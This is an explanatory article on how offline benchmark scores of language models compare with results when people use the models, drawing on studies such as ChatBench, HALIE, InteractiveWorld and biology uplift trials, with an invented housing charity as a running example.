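# Evaluating AI with people during a task, compared with offline evaluation

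## Offline and interactive evaluation defined

Evaluating an AI system means gathering evidence about how well it does something and turning that evidence into a judgement, such as a score, a ranking or a decision to buy. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Every model receives the same questions, and a program or a person scores its answers. Nobody uses the model for anything during the test. This is offline evaluation, which means scoring a model's outputs on inputs fixed in advance.

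Interactive evaluation measures what happens while a person uses an AI system to do a task. The person decides what to type, reads the reply, decides whether to believe it and perhaps asks again. The result depends on these actions as well as on the model.

### One question, two tests

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 questions from MMLU in both offline and interactive evaluations. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In one MMLU question, a number rounded to the nearest hundred is 500, and the task is to choose which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 could not be the original number. The answer is 559, which rounds to 600.

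For the offline test, the researchers gave the model the whole question, including the answer options. In one version they told the model to answer with a single letter, as several public leaderboards do. In another they gave no instruction and had a second model identify the chosen option in the free-form reply. A chatbot's replies vary from run to run, so they collected 50 answers per question from each model. A model's AI-alone accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly when given the full question directly.

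For the interactive test, a paid participant saw the question on screen next to a chat window and had to send at least one message before answering. The page blocked copying and pasting of the question because the researchers reasoned that people with a real question usually have it in their heads, not in text they can paste. Participants therefore had to phrase the question themselves. One might type "which numbers round to 500?" and choose an option from the range the model gives. Another might leave out the word "not" and get a correct answer to a different question. In either case, the participant makes the final choice. User-AI accuracy is the share of items people answer correctly with the model's help.

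Both tests use the same fixed list of questions, but only the offline test also fixes the text that reaches the model. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), illustrates how much that text can differ from the original question. For a quiz question about what share of people wanted Richard Nixon removed from office before he resigned, it lists "Nixon approval rating after watergate" among the things a user might type. Users also changed how they prompted the model over time. One reported doing better by typing the start of a sentence for the model to finish ("cancer is caused by...") than by asking a question.

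Because people differ from one another, tests with people rely on three ideas from statistics. Randomisation assigns people to versions of the test by chance, so that the groups differ at the outset only by luck. A control condition is what the comparison group is allowed to use instead of the AI system being tested. In ChatBench, participants in the control condition worked without any aid. A confidence interval is a range calculated from the sample by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%.

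ChatBench shows how the three are related. The study randomly assigned each participant a subject, a batch of questions and one of two models. On high-school mathematics, people who went straight to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 70% of answers right, and people working alone got 41%. Chang and colleagues' standard errors give 95% intervals of roughly 62 to 78% and 35 to 47%. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

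### Five arrangements

Consider an invented case. A housing charity has thirty advisers who answer tenants' questions about repairs, deposits, rent rises and eviction notices, often with the tenant waiting on the phone. It wants to give them a chat assistant and has two models to choose between. It also holds 200 old enquiries, each with an answer that a housing solicitor has approved. The charity and every figure about it are made up, but the choice it faces is an ordinary one. It could test the models in five ways, which run from the least to the most interactive:

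1. **Fixed benchmark.** The charity feeds the 200 old enquiries to both models and marks the replies against the solicitor's answers.
2. **People rating finished outputs.** Advisers read both models' replies to those enquiries and say which is clearer or more useful.
3. **Simulated user.** Another language model, instructed to play an adviser with a tenant on the line, holds a conversation with each candidate.
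4. **Study session with people.** Advisers spend an afternoon on prepared cases, some with one model, some with the other, and some with only the charity's handbook.
5. **Use in real work.** The charity installs the assistant and measures what happens on live cases.

Only the study session and the use in real work are interactive evaluation, because in both a person uses the system to get something done. Testing with a simulated user falls between offline and interactive evaluation. The simulated user's messages respond to what the model has just written, so the inputs are not fixed, but there is no real adviser who might misread a reply or recognize that it is wrong.

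Rating finished outputs is offline evaluation, though it is easily mistaken for interactive evaluation because people take part. Lee and colleagues call it human evaluation and exclude it from their account of interaction because someone who only reads and rates cannot influence what the model produces. By the time the charity's adviser sees a reply, the full enquiry has already been entered, and the reply is the same whoever reads it.

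Real advice work starts earlier than that. A tenant says her landlord wants her out by the end of the month. The adviser has to realise that the tenancy's start date matters, ask for it, and give it to the assistant. If the adviser forgets, the model answers the wrong case, and rating finished replies would not reveal the mistake. Ratings can still catch problems an answer key misses, such as a correct reply that nobody could follow over the phone, so the charity may well want them. But they are evidence about the text and provide little information about how advisers work.

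The same distinction exists in research on search engines. Kelly (2009), in *Methods for Evaluating Interactive Information Retrieval Systems with Users*, arranges studies along a continuum from system-focused to human-focused. Studies in which people only judge documents are near the system end because nobody in them searches.

### States, actions and traces

Lee and colleagues also formally describe what happens in a session. Their framework, HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation), starts from the premise that people always use a model as part of a system. The system consists of the model, a user interface, and the "system logic", which is the code that builds prompts and calls the model. If the charity redesigned the screen, its results could change even if the model stayed the same.

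A state, written sₜ, is everything the system needs to know at step t: the text in each box on the screen, plus anything hidden, such as earlier conversations. An action, aₜ, is something the user does, like typing or clicking a button. A transition function turns the current state and the action into the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = Transition(sₜ, aₜ)

What the function does depends on the action. If the action calls for the model, the system builds a prompt from the state (a step named CreatePrompt), sends it to the model and fetches the reply (QueryLM), and puts the reply on the screen (ShowCompletions). If the user fills out a survey, the new state is the old one with the survey answers added. Any other action, such as editing the text in a box, simply updates that text. The loop runs until the user does something that ends the session, and it leaves behind a record called the interaction trace:

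[(s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), …]

For the rounding question, s₁ might be a screen with the question, the four options and an empty message box. The participant types "which numbers round to 500?" (a₁), and s₂ is the same screen with the box filled. Clicking "send" (a₂) triggers the three model steps, and s₃ shows a reply giving the whole numbers from 450 to 549. The participant selects 559 (a₃) and submits it (a₄). An offline test of the same question has one prompt, one call to the model and one output, with no user actions.

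The formalism forces researchers to write down choices that are easy to overlook and that could affect how well the same model seems to keep track of context. In Lee and colleagues' quiz system, CreatePrompt copied only what the user typed, so the model received the question on the screen only if the user repeated it. Their crossword system displayed the whole chat but sent the model only the latest message, so a follow-up like "and with seven letters?" would have arrived without its context. Their summarising system included every earlier document, with the user's corrected summary, in each new prompt.

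HALIE takes its vocabulary from Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice. Researchers in reinforcement learning use these processes to find the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, as measured by a single reward. HALIE keeps the states and actions but does not search for a best policy. Its policy is whatever people actually do, and it uses several measures instead of a single reward.

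### The eight-cell grid

HALIE sorts those measures by three distinctions. The target can be the final output or the whole process. The judgement can be first-person, from the person who used the system, or third-party, from a person or program with access only to the record or the output. The criterion can be quality, such as accuracy or fluency, or preference, meaning attitudes such as enjoyment and satisfaction. Together, these distinctions make eight cells. The last column of the table gives invented equivalents for the charity.

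| Target | Judgement | Criterion | A measure from Lee and colleagues | For the charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Third-party | Quality | Accuracy of quiz answers | Solicitor marks the final advice |
| Output | Third-party | Preference | Interestingness of a metaphor | Outside readers pick the letter they would rather receive |
| Output | First-person | Quality | Consistency of a summary | Adviser rates the accuracy of the advice they gave |
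| Output | First-person | Preference | Satisfaction with the sentences written | Adviser says how satisfied they are with the letter |
| Process | Third-party | Quality | Number of queries per quiz question | Messages per case, counted from the log |
| Process | Third-party | Preference | Number of queries during a crossword | How often advisers open the assistant when they need not |
| Process | First-person | Quality | Helpfulness of the assistant | Adviser rates how much the assistant helped |
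| Process | First-person | Preference | Enjoyment of the session | Adviser says whether the work was pleasant |

A standard benchmark covers only the top row, since it scores the quality of the output from a third party's standpoint. Asking people to rate finished outputs can add the second row. The other six rows require someone who has used the system, or a record of someone using it.

The top row includes user-AI accuracy as well as benchmarks, because the person's final answer is scored against an answer key. A study can therefore be fully interactive and still report only accuracy. When Lee and colleagues filled in the rest of the grid, using 1,015 traces from five tasks, the models that did best offline did not always do best on the other measures.

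The number of queries appears in two rows because its meaning changes with the task. In the quiz, each extra query is unwanted effort. In the crossword, it can be a sign of enjoyment, and one player remarked that the puzzle might be less fun if the AI supplied all the answers. Bogers, Gäde and colleagues (2017), in *Lessons Learned from the CHiC and SBS Interactive Tracks*, point out that a long search session can likewise reflect a good experience or a bad one. The charity can learn from a log that advisers sent nine messages per case, but someone has to decide beforehand whether that number is good or bad.

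### Where the contrast comes from

The distinction between offline and interactive evaluation comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon, working at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, introduced the test collection (*Performance Evaluation in Multimedia Retrieval*, 2024). A test collection is a set of documents, a set of queries, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to which query. Anyone could test a new search method on the same collection and compare results. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2023) also calls this method "offline evaluation". It contrasts the method with user studies, which observe people in a controlled setting, and with online evaluation, which analyses the recorded behaviour of a live system's users.

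Kelly summarizes the contrast with two questions, "does this system retrieve relevant documents?" for classic evaluation and "can people use this system to retrieve relevant documents?" for interactive evaluation. Borlund (2013), in *Interactive Information Retrieval*, notes that the word "interactive" itself implies human users in this tradition.

Retrieval researchers spent years trying to make user studies as comparable as test collections. The main attempt was the Interactive Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an American series of shared evaluations. According to Kelly, the track never produced a generic framework that allowed valid comparisons between research sites. Participants disagreed with the official assessors about which documents were relevant. The standard measures assumed a list of 1,000 results, far more than anyone reads. In one year, six search topics took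 each participant about three hours. Later user studies of search systems did draw on the track's standard design and protocol.

Dialogue systems are harder to evaluate offline because each reply depends on what the user has just said, and the user can say anything. Balog and Zhai therefore conclude that nobody can build a reusable offline collection that tests such a system from end to end. Researchers mostly judged completed conversations instead. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019) argued that judgements of a static conversation miss its quality in a realistic interactive setting, and recommended evaluation by people who take part in the conversation.

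More recently, "interactive" has taken on a broader meaning. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, apply it to any test in which the system acts in a loop with tools, software environments, users or other AI agents, and in which its earlier behaviour affects what it encounters next. Their definition covers a model navigating a website with no person involved, but not a multi-turn dialogue in which every later prompt is written in advance.

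This broader kind of test is spreading fast. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) surveys 14,767 papers that introduce or update benchmarks for language models, comparing January to August of each year. The share with interactive set-ups rose from 9.5% in 2024 to 28.2% in 2026, while the share in which people directly score the results fell from 9.8% to 4.7%. A language model assigned these labels and nobody measured its error rate, but the rise in interactive set-ups is too large to be explained by a few percent of wrong labels. Wang counts a set-up as interactive if it gives any feedback that depends on the system's actions, so the rise doesn't show that more people are taking part. If a supplier told the charity that its model led an "interactive" benchmark, the charity would still need to ask whether anyone was using the model during the test.

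## How well fixed benchmarks predict results with people

The housing charity would like to rely on the cheapest of its five tests, but it needs to know whether advisers give better answers when they use a model that answers more of the 200 old enquiries correctly. The most useful evidence comes from studies that give the same items to models alone and to people using those models. ChatBench does this most directly, and researchers have made similar comparisons for voice assistants, household guidance and biology.

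### The same questions with and without a person

Chang and colleagues took their 396 questions from five MMLU subjects: elementary, high-school and college mathematics, conceptual physics, and moral scenarios, where the task is to decide whether a character in a short story did wrong. Faulty questions could distort the comparison, so they used only questions that an earlier team had screened for errors. They also ran o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, on the candidate questions and checked by hand the ones it got wrong. They tested GPT-4o as the stronger model and Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta, as the weaker one.

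For the main study, the researchers recruited 650 paid participants online and randomly assigned them to one of two conditions. Each participant answered a few questions alone and then nine with the chatbot. In the direct-to-AI condition, the chatbot was available from the start. In the answer-first condition, participants had to commit to an answer before opening the chat, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers with and without help. The researchers publicly preregistered their main analyses, which made it harder to pick out a striking comparison afterwards.

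The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Letter only" and "free text" are the two versions of the offline test. In the letter-only version, the model saw five worked examples. The last column covers the direct-to-AI condition.

| Subject | Model | Person alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 |
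| High-school maths | GPT-4o | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 |
| Physics | GPT-4o | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 |
| Elementary maths | Llama | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school maths | Llama | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths | Llama | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | Llama | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | Llama | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 |

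Letter-only scores were poor predictors of the accuracy of people using the model. Across the ten combinations of subject and model, they differed from it by an average of 21 percentage points in either direction. Free-text scores differed by an average of 10 points.

The gap between the two models also narrowed when people used them. In free text, GPT-4o led Llama by an average of 25 points. The lead was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 in the answer-first condition. If advisers did nearly as well with a small model that the charity could run on its own computers, the charity might reasonably prefer it.

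Averages over a whole subject can hide differences between questions, so Chang and colleagues also compared accuracy question by question. They used the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 when two sets of scores have a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation between the model's own free-text accuracy and user-AI accuracy was 0.45 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.46 in the answer-first condition. An r of 0.45 means that free-text accuracy accounts for about a fifth of the variation in user-AI accuracy between questions (0.45² ≈ 0.20).

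Some of that weakness could be noise, because only a handful of people answered each question with each model. If 80% of all people would get a question right, a group of five could easily score 60% or 100%. The researchers therefore simulated what they would have seen if people with the model did exactly as well as the model alone. Suppose the model's free-text accuracy on question q is p_q, and n_q people answered that question. The simulation draws a number of correct answers:

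x_q ~ Binomial(n_q, p_q)

The simulation is like tossing a coin n_q times, where each toss lands heads with probability p_q. If x_q tosses land heads, the simulated user-AI accuracy is x_q / n_q. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times and each time correlated the simulated accuracies with the model's real ones. The correlations fell between 0.88 and 0.94, so small samples cannot explain a correlation of 0.45.

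Knowing how hard a question is for people improves the prediction somewhat. A linear formula combining the model's free-text accuracy with unaided people's accuracy reached a correlation of 0.63 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.55 in the answer-first condition.

### Missing information and caught errors

To find out why the scores differed, Chang and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-4o label the conversations, so the percentages are approximate. Only 34% of conversations matched the benchmark, meaning that the participant more or less retyped the question, the model answered it and the participant submitted that answer.

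To find cases where interaction did harm, the researchers then took questions that a model had answered correctly alone in all 50 attempts and picked out the conversations in which the participant still ended up with a wrong answer. There were more than 300 of these with GPT-4o, and in most of them the participant never received a correct answer from the model. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 36%, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. Llama gave the correct answer in only 23% of its 116 such conversations.

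The participants' wording seems to be the main cause. In 69% of the failed GPT-4o conversations, the first real message was not a close rephrasing of the question. Participants often asked a related but different question and left out a fact needed for the calculation.

Participants also correctly answered some questions that the model they were using got right less than 10% of the time alone. In nearly half of these conversations (49% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama), the model had given the participant the correct answer, so the participant's wording had apparently worked better than the benchmark's. In others, the participant overruled the model, which happened more often with Llama. Some of those corrections must be luck, since a person who guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time.

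On balance, the chatbot helped. In the answer-first condition, participants with help corrected 54% of the answers they had got wrong alone and changed 10% of their correct answers to wrong ones. Probably few of the corrections came just from taking a second look at the question, because in a pilot, 63 of 66 corrected answers matched what the chatbot had told the participant.

How much information gets lost depends on how the person receives the question. ChatBench participants could not paste the question into the chat, and Chang and colleagues suggest that the free-text score is a good estimate for people who can paste it. When a tenant emails the charity, the adviser can paste in the whole message, so a free-text test on old emails may come close to the real result. During a phone call, the adviser chooses what to type, so the losses in ChatBench are a better guide.

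### Separating the format from the people

Free-text scoring cuts the average error from 21 points to 10, but the individual rows do not support attributing half of the gap to the answer format and the other half to people.

On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49% when it answered with only a letter and 85% when it answered in free text. Putting a person between the question and the model lowered the result to 70%. Free text raised the score by 36 points and the person lowered it by 15, so the two effects partly cancel and the letter-only score is 21 points below the result with people. In college mathematics they cancel more fully, and the letter-only score (44%) is closer to the result with people (52%) than the free-text score (73%) is, which shows that a badly designed test can come close to the right figure by accident.

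On elementary mathematics, Llama scored 43% when it answered with a single letter, 88% when it answered in free text, and 86% when a person used it, so the answer format explains nearly all of the gap between the benchmark and the result with people. On moral scenarios, by contrast, Llama scored 49% in free text and people using it scored 72%, but people working alone scored 79%. The people were compensating for the model's errors, and without a control condition researchers could have mistaken the 72% for a success.

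In the earliest evidence, from 2022, Lee and colleagues reported that even the model that did worst offline could do as well as the others, or better, once people used it. They tested three versions of GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, all now obsolete, and highlighted only three cases where offline and interactive results diverged. Their question-answering study covered only 30 MMLU questions, and Chang and colleagues point out that it used the letter-only method to score the models without users. The answer format may therefore also explain some of the change in the models' ranking on question answering.

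### Benchmarks that measure the wrong thing

A fixed test can also fail because its items have little to do with what people want from the system. Li, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, studied models that take speech as input. They asked 484 paid participants to say whatever they would say to a voice assistant. Each participant then read text replies from two unnamed systems and chose the better reply or called a tie. The researchers compared six systems, collecting about 500 votes on each of the 15 possible pairs, or 7,500 in total.

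To turn the votes into a ranking they used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. It gives each system i a strength βᵢ, chosen so that this formula fits the votes as closely as possible:

Pr(i preferred to j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

Two systems of equal strength each win half the time. A lead of 0.4 in β corresponds to winning about 60% of the votes.

Li and colleagues then scored the same six systems on 20 existing speech benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks reproduced the users' ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The highest τ was 0.33. Six systems form 15 pairs, so with no ties, that means ten pairs were in the same order and five were reversed. A random ordering would do at least that well about one time in four.

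Participants' favourite of the six systems was the simplest. It used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text program, to transcribe what the person said, then passed the text to a small Llama model. Participants preferred it to GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took in the audio directly. But on each of the 14 kinds of task in the benchmarks, at least one model that took in audio directly had scored higher than this system.

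Much of this is due to what participants asked. Many of the benchmarks test whether a model can detect sarcasm, emotion, accent or age from a voice, but participants mostly asked ordinary questions that a model can answer from a transcript, such as what a galaxy is. In a sample of 100 explanations of their votes, the most common reason was how detailed the reply was (31%), followed by helpfulness (24%). Accuracy came up in 11%.

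Combining several benchmarks in a statistical model helped a little, explaining 30% of the variation in preferences. Only two benchmarks had a clearly positive relationship with the votes. One of them tested whether systems could guess the speaker's age, and every system did worse than chance, so its relationship with the votes probably reflects some other difference between the systems.

In this study, the benchmarks poorly predicted what this group liked. The results are weaker evidence of how well people work with the systems, because participants saw one reply at a time and had no task to finish. Six systems is also a small number for judging a ranking.

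### One good answer or a whole task

Real help often takes many steps, but most fixed tests score one answer at a time. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with models from 2026. It simulates a home where an assistant sees what a person sees and gives spoken-style advice, such as where to look for a lost object or how to clear up broken glass. The person carries out the advice, and the program checks at the end whether everything is in the right state. There are 120 tasks, 20 in each of six categories.

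In the main experiment, another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, simulated the user. It had instructions to follow the assistant's guidance. It completed every task when the guidance was perfect and none without guidance, so failures come mostly from the assistant.

The researchers also made a fixed version of the same tasks. They stopped each episode just before the assistant had to respond, showed the model the images so far and asked one question, such as where the object was or what the person should do next. The table shows the average success rates of the eight models tested on both versions, calculated from the published scores.

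| Category | Fixed version | Live version |
|---|---|---|
| Decision (one choice, such as the cheaper supplier) | 65% | 61% |
| Accessibility (helping a blind user) | 53% | 31% |
| Planning (scheduling within limits) | 48% | 19% |
| Finding (locating a missing object) | 47% | 26% |
| Guidance (step-by-step instructions) | 44% | 13% |
| Prevention (warning before a mistake) | 68% | 28% |
| All tasks | 54% | 30% |

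The fixed version predicted live results well for decision tasks, which often depend on a single judgement. In guidance tasks, the live success rate was less than a third of the fixed success rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best fixed score for guidance, 60%, but completed 10% of those tasks live.

Some of the drop occurs because the live test requires the model to get more steps right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get through eight steps without an error only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). This calculation is rough, since an assistant can recover from some errors, but it shows that the gap would exist even if the user followed every instruction.

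Communication also mattered. GLM 5.3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had almost the same average score across nine measured abilities (58% and 59%), but GLM completed 30% of the live tasks and Fable completed 42%. Wang and colleagues link this gap to GLM's lower score for giving clear instructions (70% against 80%).

As a check, three real people took over the role of the person on 36 of the tasks. Their success rates with the four assistants tested ranged from 2 points lower to 7 points higher than the simulated person's. This suggests that the low live scores are not due only to quirks of the model that played the person, although three people is a very small sample and they were still working inside a simulator.

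### Written biology tests and laboratory work

AI developers and governments try to judge whether a model could help an untrained person do dangerous biological work. Benchmarks quickly measure what the model knows, but the risk depends on what that person can do with its help. Human uplift studies measure this by comparing people who have AI access with people in a control condition.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 beginners in biology on eight sets of written and computer-based problems. Some worked with several leading models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with the models. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio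 of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), so it is somewhat larger than the ratio of the two accuracies.

The models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them. On one set of problems, models alone scored 49% and beginners using models scored 25%. On another, the scores were 61% and 42%. The clearest exception was a set of short exam questions, where beginners using models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. That exception deserves less weight because a few participants had found some of the questions online.

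In ChatBench, people lost points mostly because they left out information. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants may also have trusted the models too little. The study reports that 83% of participants with model access tried to check what the models told them, and that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, though deferring to a model that was usually wrong would be a mistake.

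Results differed in hands-on work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed a core series of tasks, which was the main outcome.

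So few people finished in either group that the trial had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other measures tended to favour the models. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of that group completed the step. A combined analysis of all the tasks, which the researchers designed after the trial, estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit fits these results best. A doubling is possible, but a more than threefold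 increase, like the rise from 5% to 17% in the written study, looks unlikely.

In an earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), three of the five people with ChatGPT finished the experiment on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. A split at least that favourable to ChatGPT would occur about one time in four even if it made no difference. Staff also helped people who got stuck. The results are therefore compatible with a large benefit from ChatGPT or with none.

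The written study and the larger laboratory trial used similar models but differed in their participants, tasks and measures of success, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores might overstate how much models help beginners in a laboratory. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a bad answer. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

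For a safety decision, a high benchmark score is a good reason to run an uplift study, but it does not show how large the uplift is. Few successes in a laboratory study do not show that a model is safe, either. Both larger studies relied mainly on models from mid-2025, so their estimates may be too low for today's much stronger models.

### Whether stronger models close the gap

The models in ChatBench date from 2024, but the study's results suggest that the gap between fixed tests and results with people was not caused by weak models. Averaged over the five subjects, people using GPT-4o scored about 10 points below its free-text score, while people using Llama scored about 6 points above Llama's. A weak model leaves more errors for people to catch. As models improve, people have fewer chances to add something, but they can still leave out information the model needs.

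The later studies fit that reasoning. Beginners in biology still scored lower than the mid-2025 models they were using. In InteractiveWorld, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest on both versions, but its score fell from 62% on the fixed version to 42% on the live one. Longer tasks explain more of that drop than human behaviour does.

Newer models might narrow the gap if they noticed missing information and asked for it. None of these studies tested this with real people and current models. InteractiveWorld's three participants were the only real people who used a 2026 model. ChatBench's estimates of how much people lose may well be out of date, even if the reasons for the loss still apply.

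### What fixed benchmarks still predict

Fixed tests do reasonably well at ordering models that are far apart. In the direct-to-AI condition of ChatBench, people did better with GPT-4o than with Llama in all five subjects, which matches the order of the models' free-text scores. The lead was clearly larger than chance only in physics. In InteractiveWorld, eight models took both versions. Their total scores put 22 of the 28 pairs in the same order on both versions and five in the opposite order, and one pair tied on the fixed version.

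Some text benchmarks also track people's general preferences. Li and colleagues cite 2024 research in which MMLU and two other benchmarks correlated above 0.8 with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare replies from two unnamed models. That research predates current models, and preferring a reply is different from completing a task with it. Still, it shows that not all benchmarks fail as the speech benchmarks did.

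ChatBench also suggests that people are more likely to benefit from a model that scores well above what they score alone. In six of the ten combinations of subject and model, the model's free-text score was at least 16 points higher than the score of people working alone. In all six, people in the direct-to-AI condition did significantly better with the model, by 14 to 29 points. In the other four, where the model had a small lead or none, there was no significant change. This pattern was not predicted in advance and rests on only ten cases. It also fails for individual questions, where the model's accuracy correlated at only about 0.26 with people's improvement. Still, it is a reason for the charity to measure how well its advisers do with only the handbook, because a model's score is hard to interpret without that comparison.

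The charity can make its fixed test more informative at low cost by letting the models reply in free text, and perhaps by adding versions of the old enquiries that leave out details, as an adviser on the phone might. A good model would ask for a missing date instead of answering the wrong case. If one model then got 184 of the 200 enquiries right and the other got 140, the charity could fairly safely drop the second. If the scores were 184 and 176, the test would not settle the choice, because the lead would be only eight enquiries and ChatBench suggests that it could shrink further once advisers were doing the typing.

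## Deciding whether a task needs people in the evaluation

Programmers can test a payroll program against a specification, a document that fixes the right output for every input. The same hours and tax code should always give the same pay. A general-purpose language model has no such specification. If an adviser at the housing charity types "can the landlord do this?", the right reply might be a legal rule, a question about the tenancy or an instruction to phone a solicitor today. It depends on what the adviser knows, what the tenant wants, what they have already said and what the adviser will do next. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that users also differ in their goals, expertise and needs.

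An offline test has to use one version of the question and one standard for the answer. This does little harm for some tasks. To identify them, it helps to distinguish four ways the right answer, or its value, can depend on the user.

### Four sources of dependence

A request can leave out a fact that changes the answer. For example, an adviser might ask how much notice a landlord must give without mentioning that the tenant lives in the landlord's home. Models differ in how well they ask for such facts. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), several models did well on incomplete arithmetic problems when they could request all the missing facts at once, but worse when they had to gather them over several turns. GPT-5-mini did about equally well both ways.

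Requirements can also emerge during the work. An adviser is halfway through drafting a firm letter demanding repairs when the tenant mentions that she owes two months' rent and doesn't want to provoke the landlord. This wasn't in the original request because nobody knew it mattered. Requests to AI systems often build up in the same way. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) found that in about half of real conversations, some part of the request appeared only in messages before the last one.

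Some assistants store information about each user between conversations. If an adviser has spent months on council tenancies, the assistant might answer a question about a private tenancy as though it were another council case. A colleague who typed the same words could get a different answer.

Finally, the value of a reply depends on the user's ability to check it. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction. An experienced adviser notices, but a new volunteer reads it out to the tenant. Asking the assistant to check its own replies is a poor substitute for the user's checking if people then check less. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten experienced developers worked on unfamiliar software with a coding agent, a model that can edit and run code. The developers who relied most on the agent to review its own output did the least testing themselves, though ten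 people are too few to establish a general pattern.

A tester can at least try to reproduce missing information, emerging requirements and stored history without people, because they all change the text that reaches the model. No set of prompts can reproduce the user's ability to check the model's reply, which matters only after the model has replied.

### The same questions in 800 people's accounts

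Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, measured how replies in users' own accounts differ from those of a model with no memory. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 fixed questions and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers also put the questions repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no account and no record of earlier conversations. The questions were worded identically throughout, so wording cannot explain the results.

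Nine questions asked for five recommendations each, for example of films, restaurants or university subjects. The researchers used three measures of how varied the answers were: the number of different options, how often the five most popular options appeared, and Shannon entropy. If pᵢ is option i's share of all the recommendations, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

They calculated H over 100 replies, or 500 recommendations. If every reply named the same five options, H would be ln 5 ≈ 1.61. If no option ever appeared twice, it would be ln 500 ≈ 6.21.

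Replies from people's accounts were more varied than those from stateless models on all nine questions and all three measures. When asked for companies the user might like, the stateless models named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in people's accounts.

Variety is welcome in film recommendations but not in answers to factual questions. Two of the other questions came from the medical part of MMLU and two from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgements. One of the medical questions got all four answer options across people's accounts, including some that never appeared in the stateless test. The researchers had picked benchmark questions on which the stateless answers already varied, so these four questions are weak evidence of how often this happens.

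Wang, Ho and Koyejo then tried to reproduce the variety with three kinds of artificial user. For the first, they put a random conversation from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, before the question. For the second, they chose WildChat conversations similar to the question. For the third, they gave the model a short made-up profile of the user. The profiles combined descriptions at random, so one could describe a serving mayor who was also retired. Only the profiles produced as much variety as the real accounts, and they tended to produce more. Matching the variety would not show that the artificial users got the same answers as real ones.

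The researchers also ran 514 MMLU questions with ten artificial users. Scores varied more between these users than between repeated stateless runs, and Gemini scored lower with every artificial user than in any stateless run. The spread was comparable to the 3.7 points that separated first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. But the researchers didn't run this longer test with real users because of its cost, so it doesn't show that real accounts lower benchmark scores.

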